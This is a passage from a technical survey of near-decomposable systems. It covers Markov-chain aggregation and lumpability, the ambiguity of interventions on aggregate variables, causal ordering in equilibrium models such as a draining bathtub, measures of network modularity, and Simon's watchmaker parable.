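for every s. Letting the detailed system take a step and then aggregating gives the same result as aggregating first and then applying the simpler rule. Mathematicians call such an h a homomorphism, and lumpability is the case in which the rules are linear and h adds up the variables of each block. Zeigler and Weinberg accept that in practice the equation may hold only approximately, and only for the states that experiments can reach.

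One of their examples is an enzyme that turns a substance A into a product B. B can attach to the enzyme and change how fast it works. The enzyme works at rate k₀ when free, k₁ with one molecule of B attached, and k₂ with two. To replace the concentrations of these three forms with the total amount of enzyme, one needs a single rate K that gives the same output.

If the three rates are equal, K is simply their common value, and the proportions of the three forms don't matter. Zeigler and Weinberg note that this is not generally the case. They therefore assume that the three forms have reached a steady state, in which their concentrations are in the proportions 1 : P₁B : P₂B². Here B is the concentration of the product, and P₁ and P₂ are constants that depend on how readily it attaches and detaches. The common rate is then

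K(B) = (k₀ + k₁P₁B + k₂P₂B²) / (1 + P₁B + P₂B²).

K is close to k₀ when there is little product, because most of the enzyme is free, and close to k₂ when there is a lot. This is the same calculation as averaging a block's outgoing links over its internal equilibrium, and it has the same limitation, giving the wrong rate if the concentration of B changes faster than the molecules attach and detach.

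### Nearly lumpable chains and why the bounds can be loose

A chain is quasi-lumpable if slightly lowering some entries of P can make the totals between different blocks equal. Dayar and Stewart prove that every nearly decomposable chain is quasi-lumpable. Each total between two blocks lies between zero and the coupling ε, so reducing all of them to the smallest in their block removes at most ε from a state.

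Dayar and Stewart use this to find bounds on the long-run block totals. They collect the removed probability in an extra state, then return all of it to one block at a time. Each choice of block gives an extreme solution, and the true totals must lie between these extremes. The calculation is small because each solution has only one unknown per block, plus one for the extra state.

They tested the method on an eight-state matrix of Courtois's with three blocks and a coupling of 0.001.

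| Block | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.339 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The bounds for the first two blocks are loose despite the very weak coupling. Two of the three states in block 1 send 0.0009 of their probability to block 2 at each step, and the other sends 0.0003. The difference of 0.0006 is tiny compared with 1 but twice the smaller link, and the long-run totals are sensitive to relative errors in weak links.

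Courtois's procedure does much better on the same matrix because it uses the links inside the blocks. In isolation, block 1 settles with 18 per cent of its probability in the state with the weaker link, which gives an average link to block 2 of 0.00079. Continuing the calculation gives a total of 0.223 for block 1, correct to three decimal places. Dayar and Stewart's bounds allow for every division of probability inside the blocks, including divisions that the chain never approaches.

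The result for block 3 is exact because every state in blocks 1 and 2 sends 0.0001 to block 3, and every state in block 3 sends a total of 0.0001 to the other two blocks. The system is therefore lumpable into two groups, blocks 1 and 2 together and block 3 alone, with equal flows in both directions.

The bounds for the original four-state chain are as loose as possible. Each of its blocks has a state with no outside link, so the smallest total is zero in both directions, and the method gives bounds of 0 and 1 for each block. Dayar and Stewart warn against this situation, in which lowering the entries cuts the connections between blocks.

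Strong links can make the bounds tighter. Another of their examples has two blocks of three states. Each state in the first block sends 0.41 or 0.42 of its probability to the second, and each state in the second sends back 0.67 or 0.68. These differences of 0.01 are more than ten times those in Courtois's matrix, but they are small compared with the flows. The first block's long-run total probability must lie between 0.67/(0.67 + 0.42) ≈ 0.615 and 0.68/(0.68 + 0.41) ≈ 0.624.

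### Equal weights or internal equilibrium

When a chain is not lumpable, one must choose how to average the differing links of the states in a block. Shpak and colleagues compare two rules. The first weights the states by the block's internal equilibrium, as Courtois does. The second uses the aggregate matrix that minimises the squared error in the next block totals, without assuming that the blocks have settled. When the aggregates are plain block totals, the second rule gives every state in a block the same weight.

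The weights make no difference in a lumpable chain, but in other chains either rule can be better. The next table compares the rules on two chains from this section and a third whose rows are (0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05), (0, 0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and, for both states 3 and 4, (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25). All three chains have the blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

| Chain | Exact long-run total of block A | With equal weights | With internal equilibrium |
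|---|---|---|---|
| lumpable, coupling 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| nearly decomposable, coupling 0.03 | 0.503 | 0.348 | 0.500 |
| neither, coupling 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.357 |

In the third chain, state 1 sends most of its probability to state 2, and state 2 sends most of its probability out of the block. Closing the block keeps this probability in state 2, so state 2 holds all of the block's probability at the internal equilibrium. In the full chain, the probability leaves state 2 before it can build up, and the two states end up with equal shares.

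Shpak and colleagues report a similar split in their models of evolution. They expect the internal-equilibrium rule to be best after the blocks have settled, and say that the equal-weights rule sometimes gives reasonable results where the other fails. In the one case they describe in detail, which has 32 genotypes and two fitness peaks, the internal-equilibrium rule works better. One peak is slightly higher, but the genotypes around it have low fitness, while those around the lower peak are nearly as fit as the peak itself.

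With a mutation rate of 0.1 per gene, the population settles around the lower, broader peak. The internal-equilibrium rule predicts this only roughly, while the least-squares rule wrongly places the population at the higher peak. With a mutation rate of 0.001, the population settles at the higher peak, and both rules are accurate.

It is hard to see why the least-squares rule failed here. Under the paper's fitness formula, the 16 genotypes in the broad peak's block have an average fitness of about 0.84, compared with 0.10 for the 16 in the sharp peak's block, so equal weights should also favour the broad peak. The example is therefore weak evidence about when each rule works.

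### Exact for some starting distributions

Lumpability guarantees exact totals for every starting distribution. A weaker requirement is that the totals be exact for the distributions that actually occur. Shpak and colleagues discuss a biological example with two genes that mutate independently and whose effects on fitness multiply. If the variants of one gene are initially distributed independently of the variants of the other, they remain so, and the relative frequencies of each gene's variants change in a way that doesn't depend on the other gene, even if the mutation rate isn't low.

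This condition differs from the one in Simon and Ando's theorem. Settling within blocks would usually create correlations between the genes, so Shpak and colleagues treat the two conditions as independent reasons why a few frequencies can be enough to describe evolution.

*Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, a bachelor's thesis, goes further and drops the requirement that the aggregates correspond to groups of states. It looks for a few patterns, the rows of a matrix A, such that a mixture of them always turns into another mixture of them. The condition is

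ΠA = AP,

where Π is the rule for the amounts of each pattern. If the starting distribution is such a mixture, multiplying by Π at each step gives the amounts at any later time, and A converts them back into the probabilities of all the states. In a nearly decomposable chain, the internal equilibria of the blocks satisfy this condition approximately.

To find the smallest set of patterns, the thesis uses the Arnoldi iteration, a method designed for computing eigenvalues. It starts with the initial distribution p and adds pP, pP² and so on, each time keeping only the part that is not a combination of the earlier patterns. When nothing new remains, the patterns describe the chain exactly, and the thesis proves that no smaller set can do so. Stopping earlier, with j patterns, gives a description that is exact for the first j − 1 steps. The amounts can be negative, so the smaller system need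 not be a Markov chain.

The number of patterns needed depends on the starting distribution. A chain that starts in its long-run equilibrium needs only one. The lumpable chain with a coupling of 0.5 needs four if it starts in state 1, because all four of its modes are then present. That is no smaller than the original description, even though two numbers are enough for the block totals. The difference arises because the thesis requires an aggregation to reproduce the probability of every state, while lumpability requires only that the totals be correct.

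The thesis also compares the Arnoldi method with Exlump, an existing method for finding aggregations. When Exlump found an exact aggregation, it usually had similar or smaller errors and ran much faster. The Arnoldi method found usable aggregations for some chains where Exlump found none, but deciding how many patterns to keep took a lot of computation.

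## Setting an aggregate variable: when an intervention on it has a definite effect

Everything so far concerns systems that run undisturbed after they start. People also try to change systems through their aggregates, for example by raising a room's mean temperature or lowering a patient's total cholesterol. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of letting the system determine it. Setting an aggregate is harder to define than setting a single variable, because many arrangements of the underlying variables give the aggregate the same value, and those arrangements may have different effects.

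Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with invented figures for two kinds of cholesterol. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL helps to prevent it. A patient's total is medium if one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL, compared with about 0.48 in the whole population. Setting the total to medium may therefore raise or lower the risk, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one diet or drug would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would not show that another might produce the same total and the opposite result.

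In this example, nothing brings HDL and LDL back to a fixed ratio, so the way someone sets the total matters indefinitely. In a nearly decomposable system, by contrast, the links inside each block restore its proportions.

### How much the choice of state matters

Suppose someone puts all the probability of the original four-state chain into block A. They can put it in state 1 or state 2, and the block's total probability is 1 either way. After three steps, block B has 1.9 per cent of the probability if it all started in state 1 and 5.0 per cent if it all started in state 2.

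The gap comes from the time before block A settles. At the start, the two cases differ by a whole unit of probability in state 2, the only state with a link to block B. The links inside block A multiply this difference by 0.1 at each step, and 0.03 of whatever remains leaves for block B. Ignoring the little that comes back, the gap adds up to

0.03 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) = 0.03 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.033.

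The exact gap after three steps is 0.032. In general, the gap is about ε/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the isolated block. The same ratio determines the error of Courtois's estimate. For larger blocks, the ratio gives only the gap's order of magnitude, because differences between their states may at first shrink more slowly than by a factor of λ per step.

Fast settling and weak links therefore limit the ambiguity but don't remove it. Making the links ten times weaker reduces the gap to about 0.003. In the version of the chain with the slow block, the formula's limit is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, and the choice of starting state still changes block A's total by about 46 percentage points after 34 steps.

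The gap in the original chain is also small compared with the effect of the intervention. After 34 steps, block A has 76 or 74 per cent of the probability if everything started in A, depending on the starting state, and 24 or 25 per cent if everything started in B. The choice of block changes this share by about 50 percentage points, while the choice of state within the block changes it by one or two. Both differences then fade at the same slow rate, so the ambiguity remains about 2 or 3 per cent of the effect.

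Instead of intervening once at the start, we could hold block A's total at 1 by replacing whatever leaks out. The block then loses between 0.00968 and 0.01 per step, depending on which state receives the replacement. These are the same bounds on the rate as before. The ambiguity now lasts as long as the intervention does, but it is only about 3 per cent of the flow.

### No ambiguity when all states have the same effect

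In a lumpable system, every state in a block sends the same total probability to each of the other blocks, so the gap is exactly zero for the block totals, even if the links between blocks are strong.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a similar condition for systems of causes and effects. They warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. In one of their examples, each effect is a weighted sum of many causes plus its own disturbance. If every cause has the same total weight over all the effects, setting the individual causes changes the average effect only through the average cause.

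An intervention can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But another disease depends on HDL alone. Its probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if HDL is low, so the same intervention has no definite effect on that disease. Likewise, lumpability makes the effect on block totals definite, but the probabilities of the separate states still depend on where the chain started.

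Exact equalities of this kind are a problem for algorithms that infer causes from data, which usually assume that two variables are never independent through a numerical coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines point out that this assumption would rule out the determinate effect in their second version, so they modify the assumption. They also find that when the algorithms allow for ambiguous manipulations, they return "can't tell" more often. An algorithm that assumes manipulations are unambiguous concludes, for example, that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease that depends on HDL, even though a diet that changes the total by changing HDL does affect that disease.

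### Totals that change while the block settles

The limit on the ambiguity in the four-state chain depends on the fact that an isolated block conserves probability. A room conserves heat in the same way. Many linear systems have no such conserved total, and Iwasaki and Bhandari extended Courtois's procedure to them:

1. Isolate each block and find its slowest mode. Once the faster modes have faded, the block's variables stay in the proportions of this mode, even if the block as a whole grows or shrinks.
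2. Define the block's aggregate as the sum of its variables, and add up their equations.
3. Replace each variable in the result with its share of its block's aggregate.

Their example has four species in two blocks. With a prime for the rate of change, the equations inside one block are

x₁′ = −50x₁ + 23x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂,

and the links from the other block have strengths of 0.001 and 0.002. One mode fades at a rate of 49.5 and the other at 0.565. In the slower mode, the first species makes up 31.8 per cent of the total and the second 68.2 per cent. Adding the two equations and inserting these shares gives y′ = −0.565y for the block's total y, plus a small term for the other block.

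The method works with one aggregate per block only if the slowest mode of every block is slower than all the remaining modes of every block. If a block has several slow modes, Iwasaki and Bhandari give it one aggregate for each. They left the analysis of the error to future work.

The procedure describes a block that has already settled, so it may not predict what happens after someone sets the aggregate, as their own equations show. In this example, x₁ and x₂ are deviations from a balanced population, so they can be negative, and the links to the other block are left out. Someone sets the total to 100, using either the first species alone or the second alone. By time 0.2 the fast mode has disappeared, and the aggregate equation gives a total of 89 in both cases. The full equations give about −3 in the first case and 132 in the second.

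This ambiguity arises even though there are no links between blocks, because the total changes while the block settles, by an amount that depends on which species someone added. To have a definite effect, an intervention has to set a quantity that the fast mode doesn't affect. In this block, that quantity is x₂ − 0.02x₁, which decays at the slow rate of 0.565 from the start. The weights matter for an intervention, although almost any weighted sum will predict the block's behaviour once it has settled, because the proportions are then fixed. In a nearly decomposable Markov chain, the right weights are nearly equal within each block, so the plain total is a good choice.

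### A bathtub at two time scales

Some variables in a system may not need to be grouped into totals, because they respond so quickly to others that one can treat them as settled. In *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (1988), Iwasaki worked out which causal relations remain when a model combines settled variables with changing ones, and she developed the method further with Simon in 1994. The method builds on Simon's earlier idea of causal ordering. Equations have no direction, but if each one represents a separate mechanism, the order in which one can solve them indicates which variables depend on which.

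The main example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. The pressure at the bottom is proportional to the amount of water, and the outflow is proportional to the pressure and the size of the drain. Suppose that 10 litres flow in every minute and that the outflow per minute is a tenth of the water in the tub. The water then settles at 100 litres.

At equilibrium, outflow equals inflow. The inflow and the size of the drain are given from outside, so the first thing one can solve for is the outflow, which must be 10 litres a minute. The outflow and the size of the drain then determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the amount of water. The causal graph is

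inflow → outflow → pressure → water,

with another arrow from the drain to the pressure. This looks backwards, because one would expect the water to produce the pressure and the pressure to drive the outflow. But the graph correctly describes what happens in the long run if someone changes the tap or the drain. Doubling the size of the drain raises the outflow to 20 litres a minute at first. The water then falls until the outflow is 10 again, with 50 litres left in the tub. The drain thus affects the final pressure and amount of water but not the final outflow.

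For a shorter period, Iwasaki drops the assumption that outflow equals inflow and gives the water a rate of change, inflow minus outflow. The pressure and the outflow still count as settled, since they respond to the water almost at once. The graph now has the expected order,

water → pressure → outflow,

and the drain affects the outflow directly. Inflow and outflow act back on the water through its rate of change, which takes time.

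Two operations simplify a fully dynamic model. Equilibrating a variable sets its rate of change to zero, assuming that it adjusts very quickly. Exogenising a variable removes the influence of the other variables on it, assuming that it responds very slowly. A variable that hardly changes can then be treated as a constant, as the size of the drain is here.

The modeller can't choose freely which variables to equilibrate. If the pressure and the outflow responded slowly, the modeller couldn't sensibly treat the inflow and outflow as already back in balance, because the inflow affects the outflow only through the water and the pressure. A model built that way would give the inflow and the outflow separate fixed values and also require them to be equal, while leaving the amount of water undetermined. Iwasaki proved that this can't happen with self-regulating variables, whose own values affect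 their rates of change, because equilibrating any number of them leaves a model with the right number of independent equations.

As Iwasaki notes, Simon and Ando's theorem justifies these simplifications. Differences inside a block change quickly, so one can treat them as already in equilibrium when studying the long run. Other blocks affect it slowly, so one can treat their influence as fixed when studying the short run.

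### Whether causes depend on the time scale

Weinberger concludes more broadly from these models that the causal graph of a nearly decomposable system depends on the period one considers. On Simon's account, a causal graph rests on assumptions about which variables are independent of each other and which are exogenous, meaning determined from outside. In such a system, the right assumptions depend on the period.

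The bathtub illustrates the connection with near-decomposability. Weinberger treats the inflow as one subsystem, and the water, pressure, drain and outflow as another. In the second, pressure and outflow quickly adjust to the current amount of water. The amount of water changes slowly, which limits how fast the system reaches equilibrium. The difference between inflow and outflow measures how far the system is from equilibrium, and Weinberger regards it as an aggregate influence in Simon's sense. He leaves open whether such influences are genuinely causal.

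Time scale can matter even in a graph that does not represent time. Wheat production depends on rainfall and the area planted, and over a few years rainfall can safely be treated as exogenous. Over a century, farming can affect the climate, so this assumption may fail. A graph with an arrow from rain to wheat and none back is therefore an idealisation suited to shorter periods.

Simulations in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) support the claim that the causal graph changes with the time scale. Dash identified four correct causal structures for a filling bathtub, each for a different time scale. An algorithm that infers causal graphs from data recovered all four in sequence as the time step varied.

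One might object that the dependence on time scale belongs to the description and not to the causes. A sufficiently detailed dynamic model would contain both the immediate rise in outflow when someone opens the drain and its later return to 10 litres a minute. The two graphs would then summarize the same model for different delays. Weinberger replies that independence and exogeneity are basic to causal models, so a model without assumptions about time scale may not be possible. Iwasaki's fully dynamic bathtub model gives this reply some support, because it still includes the assumption that the water doesn't affect the tap or the drain. Although the choice of graph depends on the time scale, it isn't arbitrary, because how the outflow responds to the drain over a given period is a matter of fact.

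### When a settled model gives the wrong answer

Choosing the right time scale is not always enough. Scientists often build a causal model from relations that hold at equilibrium and then use it to predict the effects of interventions. Dash shows that these predictions sometimes differ from the result of intervening in the dynamic model and letting the changed system settle.

In this comparison, setting a variable means disconnecting it from its usual causes and holding it at a fixed value for all time. The table below shows this for the bathtub, using the figures above.

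| Intervention | Set the variable, then let the tub settle | Use the equilibrium graph |
|---|---|---|
| double the size of the drain | outflow 10, water 50 litres | outflow 10, water 50 litres |
| double the inflow | outflow 20, water 200 litres | outflow 20, water 200 litres |
| hold the water at 110 litres | outflow 11 | outflow 10 |
| hold the outflow at 8 with a pump | water rises by 2 litres a minute without limit | water 80 litres |

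The equilibrium graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the tap and the drain, but not on the water or the outflow. These errors do not disappear with time. If someone keeps topping the tub up to 110 litres, the outflow stays at 11 litres a minute for as long as they continue.

Outflow equals inflow at equilibrium only because of a feedback loop, in which the water level rises or falls until they match. Holding the water level or the outflow fixed breaks this loop, but the equilibrium graph still contains the resulting equation. Changing the tap or the drain leaves the loop intact, so the equation remains valid.

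Dash's main example is a gas under a movable piston. If someone fixes the force on the bottom of the piston, the system no longer has an equilibrium, just as the tub with the pump has none. Dash proves that in a class of models with feedback, manipulating certain variables makes the system unstable, and argues that such models are common. A causal discovery algorithm may find the correct graph for equilibrium data from such a model, but that graph will not correctly predict the effects of these interventions.

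The level of detail matters too. Dash found that the prediction for the height of the piston can be right or wrong depending on the resolution of the gas model. The bathtub has the same property. One can leave out the pressure and write the rate of change of the water as

inflow − 0.1 × water.

The water is now self-regulating. At equilibrium, the inflow and the drain determine the water, and the water determines the outflow. Holding the water at 110 litres therefore gives the correct outflow of 11. Dash finds that it makes no difference whether a variable is set before or after the model settles for models of this type, in which the settled variable is self-regulating and settling it removes the feedback loop. The shorter model still cannot represent the effect of the pump on the water, because its equation for the water doesn't include the outflow separately.

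Given these results, the equilibrium graph in Weinberger's account is the right one for a long time scale only if the intervention leaves the adjustment mechanisms in place. He mentions that it is puzzling whether anyone could set the pressure and the outflow independently in the equilibrium model, but does not pursue the question.

In a nearly decomposable system, the fast variables usually regulate themselves. An imbalance inside block A, for example, fades because of the block's own links, whatever the block's total. Setting the total leaves those links in place, so the aggregate model still applies after a few steps. The model can fail when an intervention keeps the block from reaching its internal equilibrium, such as by holding a single state fixed. The model predicts that block A loses 1 per cent of its probability per step. But if someone moves the contents of state 2 back to state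 1 after every step, the block loses none, and if they keep everything in state 2 instead, it loses 3 per cent.

### Measuring how well an aggregate model predicts interventions

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines a way to measure this ambiguity. The definition starts from a detailed causal model, a high-level model and a function τ that maps every detailed state to a high-level one. The function τ also determines which detailed interventions count as ways of carrying out a given high-level intervention. One can then get a high-level result either by intervening in the detailed model and applying τ to the outcome, or by translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model. If the two results always agree, the abstraction is exact. If they differ by at most α for every allowed intervention and all background conditions,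 the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. The user chooses how to measure the distance between results. A separate function matches the background conditions of the two models, and the definition uses whichever match gives the smallest error.

Taking the worst case can be too strict. A room can have a mean temperature of 70 °F when one corner is extremely hot and the rest is frozen, but nobody heats a room that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages the error over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by their probability. If a heater has a fan, for example, the air will probably be fairly evenly warm. This version requires information about how people carry out the intervention, and its average error may be small only because the ways that produce large errors are rare.

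Near-decomposability makes some of the information about how a total was set unnecessary. The links inside a block even out its contents, so after a short time even an unusual way of setting the total has nearly the usual effect. Suppose each allowed intervention on the four-state chain puts all the probability in one state, and the high-level model is Courtois's aggregate system, in which each block passes 1 per cent of its total to the other at every step. The model's prediction for block A's total is then never wrong by more than about 0.021. In the version with the slow block, the same construction is wrong by 0.30 after 34 steps.

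The definition applies to any pair of models, so researchers can also use it for trained neural networks. But it doesn't provide a way to find the high-level model and τ, or a reason to expect α to be small. For nearly decomposable systems, Simon and Ando's theorem and Courtois's method provide much of what is missing. The blocks determine τ, their internal equilibria determine the high-level rule, and ε/(1 − λ) gives the approximate size of α. The blocks' settling time determines how soon the proportions inside them, and not just their totals, become predictable.

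## Near-decomposability and modularity

Simon's 1962 lecture, as Levin notes, interweaves complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Modularity has several meanings, and none is the same as near-decomposability, though later writers have often equated the two. People may call a system modular because its links are dense inside groups and sparse between them, because its parts do different jobs, or because someone can change one part without changing the rest. Chen and Crilly (2015), in *Modularity and Complexity*, find a similar difference between professions. Designers want parts that they can make and modify separately, while scientists group elements to make a system easier to understand.

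### Dense links inside groups

The usual measure of dense grouping is a number Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For a network divided into groups, let eᵢᵢ be the fraction of all links that lie inside group i, and aᵢ the fraction of link ends that belong to it. Then

Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²).

If links joined nodes at random, a fraction aᵢ² of them would fall inside group i. Q is therefore the fraction of links that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected by chance. It can't exceed 1, and networks with clear groups usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

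Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008), in *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, rewrite the formula as

Q = 1 − Cut − Σ aᵢ²,

where Cut is the fraction of links that run between groups. This is also the long-run probability that a random walker on the network changes groups in one step. Cut is therefore an average over all nodes, whereas the coupling ε is the largest value for any one state.

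Because Q describes a single step, it doesn't measure how fast a group settles. Suppose a ring of 100 nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, is divided into ten arcs of ten. Ten links cross a boundary and each arc has a tenth of the link ends, so Q is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the usual range. Yet the ring has no blocks. An isolated arc has a relaxation time of about 20 steps, but a walker who has been in an arc for a while stays for only about 25 more. Moving every boundary along by one node also gives the same Q.

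Near-decomposability doesn't guarantee a high Q either. If Q is calculated from long-run probabilities instead of fractions of links, the four-state chain has a Q of 0.49, because Q can't exceed 0.5 with two groups. If one block had 95 per cent of the total probability and the other had 5 per cent, Q would be below 0.1 however weak the links between them were.

Longer random walks bring modularity closer to near-decomposability. For each group, Delvenne and colleagues calculate the probability that a walker is in that group both at the start and after t steps, then subtract the probability expected by chance. They sum these differences over the groups, and the stability of a division is the lowest value of the sum at any time up to t. At t = 1 the sum is Q. In a network of 379 collaborating researchers, the division with the highest Q had 21 groups, but it was the most stable only over a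 short range of times. A division into five groups was the most stable over a long range, which makes those groups better candidates for blocks. *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (2015) equates high stability with time-scale separation, while severability, described earlier, measures the mixing inside a group directly.

### Parts that do different jobs

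Near-decomposability is defined by the strength of links, so the blocks can do the same job or different ones. The rooms in Simon's building all store heat, while the levels of memory in Courtois's computer do different jobs, but both systems are nearly decomposable.

Parts can also specialise without being nearly independent. *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, by Watson and Pollack, gives the example of a vehicle's engine, which has many internal details but can't do its job unless it is connected to the rest of the vehicle. When the driver engages the clutch, the speeds of the engine and the wheels adjust to each other almost at once, and over a whole journey they behave as one block. Watson and Pollack say much the same of a cell in a body and a gene in a genome. For them, a module is a part whose internal details affect the rest of the system only through a few variables,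 though the effect of those variables may be large.

### Changing one part alone

Near-decomposability provides a limited form of this third property. Suppose block B of the four-state chain is changed internally, so that state 3 passes only 0.1 of its probability to state 4 at each step instead of 0.5. The proportions inside block A stay the same, with state 1 still holding 67.7 per cent of the block's long-run probability. But block A's long-run total drops from 50 to 28 per cent, because state 4 is the only exit from block B and now holds less probability.

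The lumpable chain with a coupling of 0.5 has the opposite combination. Its blocks are strongly linked, but the block totals develop exactly as before if the links inside the blocks are rearranged, as long as each state keeps the same total probability of moving to each block.

*Optimal modularity* (Frenken and Mendritzki, 2011) defines modules as subsystems that depend on each other only through interface standards. A standard has no function of its own but affects the functions of other elements. Once designers have fixed the standards, they can improve each module separately.

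Their model counts how many designs one has to try to be sure of finding the best. If nine elements have two settings each and all affect each other, the number is 2⁹ = 512. If the elements are instead split into three modules of three, with three standards, there are eight ways to set the standards. For each of these, designers can search all the modules at the same time in eight trials, for a total of 64. In general, N elements with A settings each, split into M modules with M standards, take A^(N/M + M) trials, and this number is lowest when M is the square root of N. Nine modules and nine standards would take 1,024 trials, twice as many as having no modules at all.

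Frenken and Mendritzki consider their definition close to Simon's. But each standard in the model affects every function, so even a narrow link through one standard can be strong enough to change the best design of every module.

Watson and Pollack show that even weak links between parts can prevent people from choosing the best state of one part without considering the others. Their example has four genes in two pairs, with each gene either high or low. At each step, the probability that a gene will be high is the share of its incoming links that come from high genes. Suppose each gene has ten links from itself, ten from its partner and one from each gene in the other pair. If the other pair is high, a high pair is certain to stay unchanged, while a low pair has an 83 per cent chance of staying unchanged and a mixed pair has a 25 per cent chance. If the other pair is low, the results for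 high and low pairs are reversed.

The most stable state of a pair therefore depends on the other pair, however weak the links between them. Weak links make the difference small, so a mismatch can last a long time. This is consistent with Simon's two propositions, and Watson and Pollack say the system meets his criteria.

A mixed pair is never the most stable, so two of the pair's four states can be ruled out without knowing the rest of the system. Watson and Pollack count how many of a module's C states could be the best one in some context, and call this number C′. If C′ is 1, the module is separable. If C′ equals C, looking at the module alone rules out no states. The pair falls in between, with C = 4 and C′ = 2, and they call such cases modular interdependency.

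### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why complex systems tend to be hierarchical. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

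Let p be the probability of an interruption while adding a part, and Eₙ the expected number of additions needed to complete an assembly of n parts. After completing n − 1 parts, the watchmaker makes one more addition, and with probability p he has to start again. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ, which gives

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

Tempus needs E₁₀₀₀ additions for each watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten, so he needs 111 × E₁₀.

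| Chance of interruption per part | Additions by Tempus | Additions by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 0.02 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

For p = 0.01, Simon calculated a ratio of about 4,000, twice the correct figure. He multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost in an interrupted attempt, which he took to be 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. This works for Tempus, who almost never finishes. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each successful attempt takes ten additions, so Simon counted only about half of Hora's work.

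The error matters less than the effect of p, the probability of an interruption at each addition. Below about one interruption in 5,000 additions, Hora is slightly slower than Tempus, because putting the subassemblies together is extra work. Simon didn't take the figure of 4,000 seriously as an estimate for evolution. He thought his assumptions understated the advantage of hierarchy, probably by a large factor.

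### Stable forms and assembly from parts

The parable assumes stable intermediate forms. The saving comes from these forms, and the formula shows that they don't have to be arranged in a hierarchy. If Hora made 40 subassemblies of 25 parts and joined them directly, he would need 1,192 additions at p = 0.01, nearly as few as with two intermediate levels. If Tempus's watch became stable after every tenth part, he would need only 1,057, fewer than Hora, without making any subassemblies.

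Simon anticipated this case. He counted nylon as a hierarchy with a span of one because it is a long chain of identical units and is fairly stable at any length. Counting such chains as hierarchies protects the conclusion that complex things are hierarchical, but makes it a weaker claim.

Stable parts may also stop being separate once they combine. Hydrogen and oxygen molecules are stable on their own, but they break up when they react to form water. The argument therefore leads to near-decomposability only with the further premise that the bonds inside a subassembly remain stronger than those between subassemblies.

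The other main premise is that complex things form by assembly. This describes molecules better than animals, which grow from a single cell. But some major steps in evolution involved existing organisms joining together. Watson and Pollack mention the cells of plants and animals, whose organelles originated when simpler cells united.

They also object that both watchmakers already know how the parts fit together, whereas evolution has to search for designs that work. Another of Simon's examples does involve search. It is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, and opening it by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

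But the dials are completely independent, so grouping them makes no difference. Watson and Pollack imagine a larger safe that makes an extra click whenever a group of ten dials is correct, and the extra click saves no work. They then change the safe so that several settings of each dial click, but only one of them is correct. With two such settings per dial, someone who has found all the clicks still has up to 1,024 combinations to try. The clicks still narrow the search, even though the right setting for one dial can't be confirmed without the others.

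### How selection might produce modularity

In his 2002 article, Simon based his argument on the speed of improvement rather than the survival of unfinished assemblies. Under the usual conditions of natural selection, with mutation, crossover or both, he argued, nearly decomposable organisms should gain fitness much faster than others. He offered this as the reason all multicelled organisms seem to be nearly decomposable. Frenken and Mendritzki report that simulations tend to confirm that modular systems improve faster, although the studies define modularity differently and make different assumptions about search.

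In Watson and Pollack's model, the advantage depends on how new variants arise. A string of four genes scores one point per gene, two more if the first two genes match, two more if the last two match, and four more if all four match. The string 0011 scores 8. Changing any one gene lowers the score to 6, while changing a whole pair gives 0000 or 1111, which score 12. In longer strings built the same way, the time mutation needs to find the best string grows exponentially with the number of genes. Recombination can exchange whole pairs and larger groups between organisms, and it can find the best string in polynomial time under certain assumptions, including a diverse population and related genes lying close together.

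William Wimsatt and J. C. Schank described a different difficulty in an abstract in ISHPSSB's *Modularity in Complex Natural Systems (Remembering Herb Simon)* (2001), the programme of a session at a conference on the history and philosophy of biology. In their simulations, selection on many genes at once coupled elements that seemed unrelated. One way this can happen is that selection acts on whole organisms, so a useful gene may disappear because its carrier also has a harmful one, even if the two genes have separate effects. The abstract is too short to show how much this slows modular systems down.

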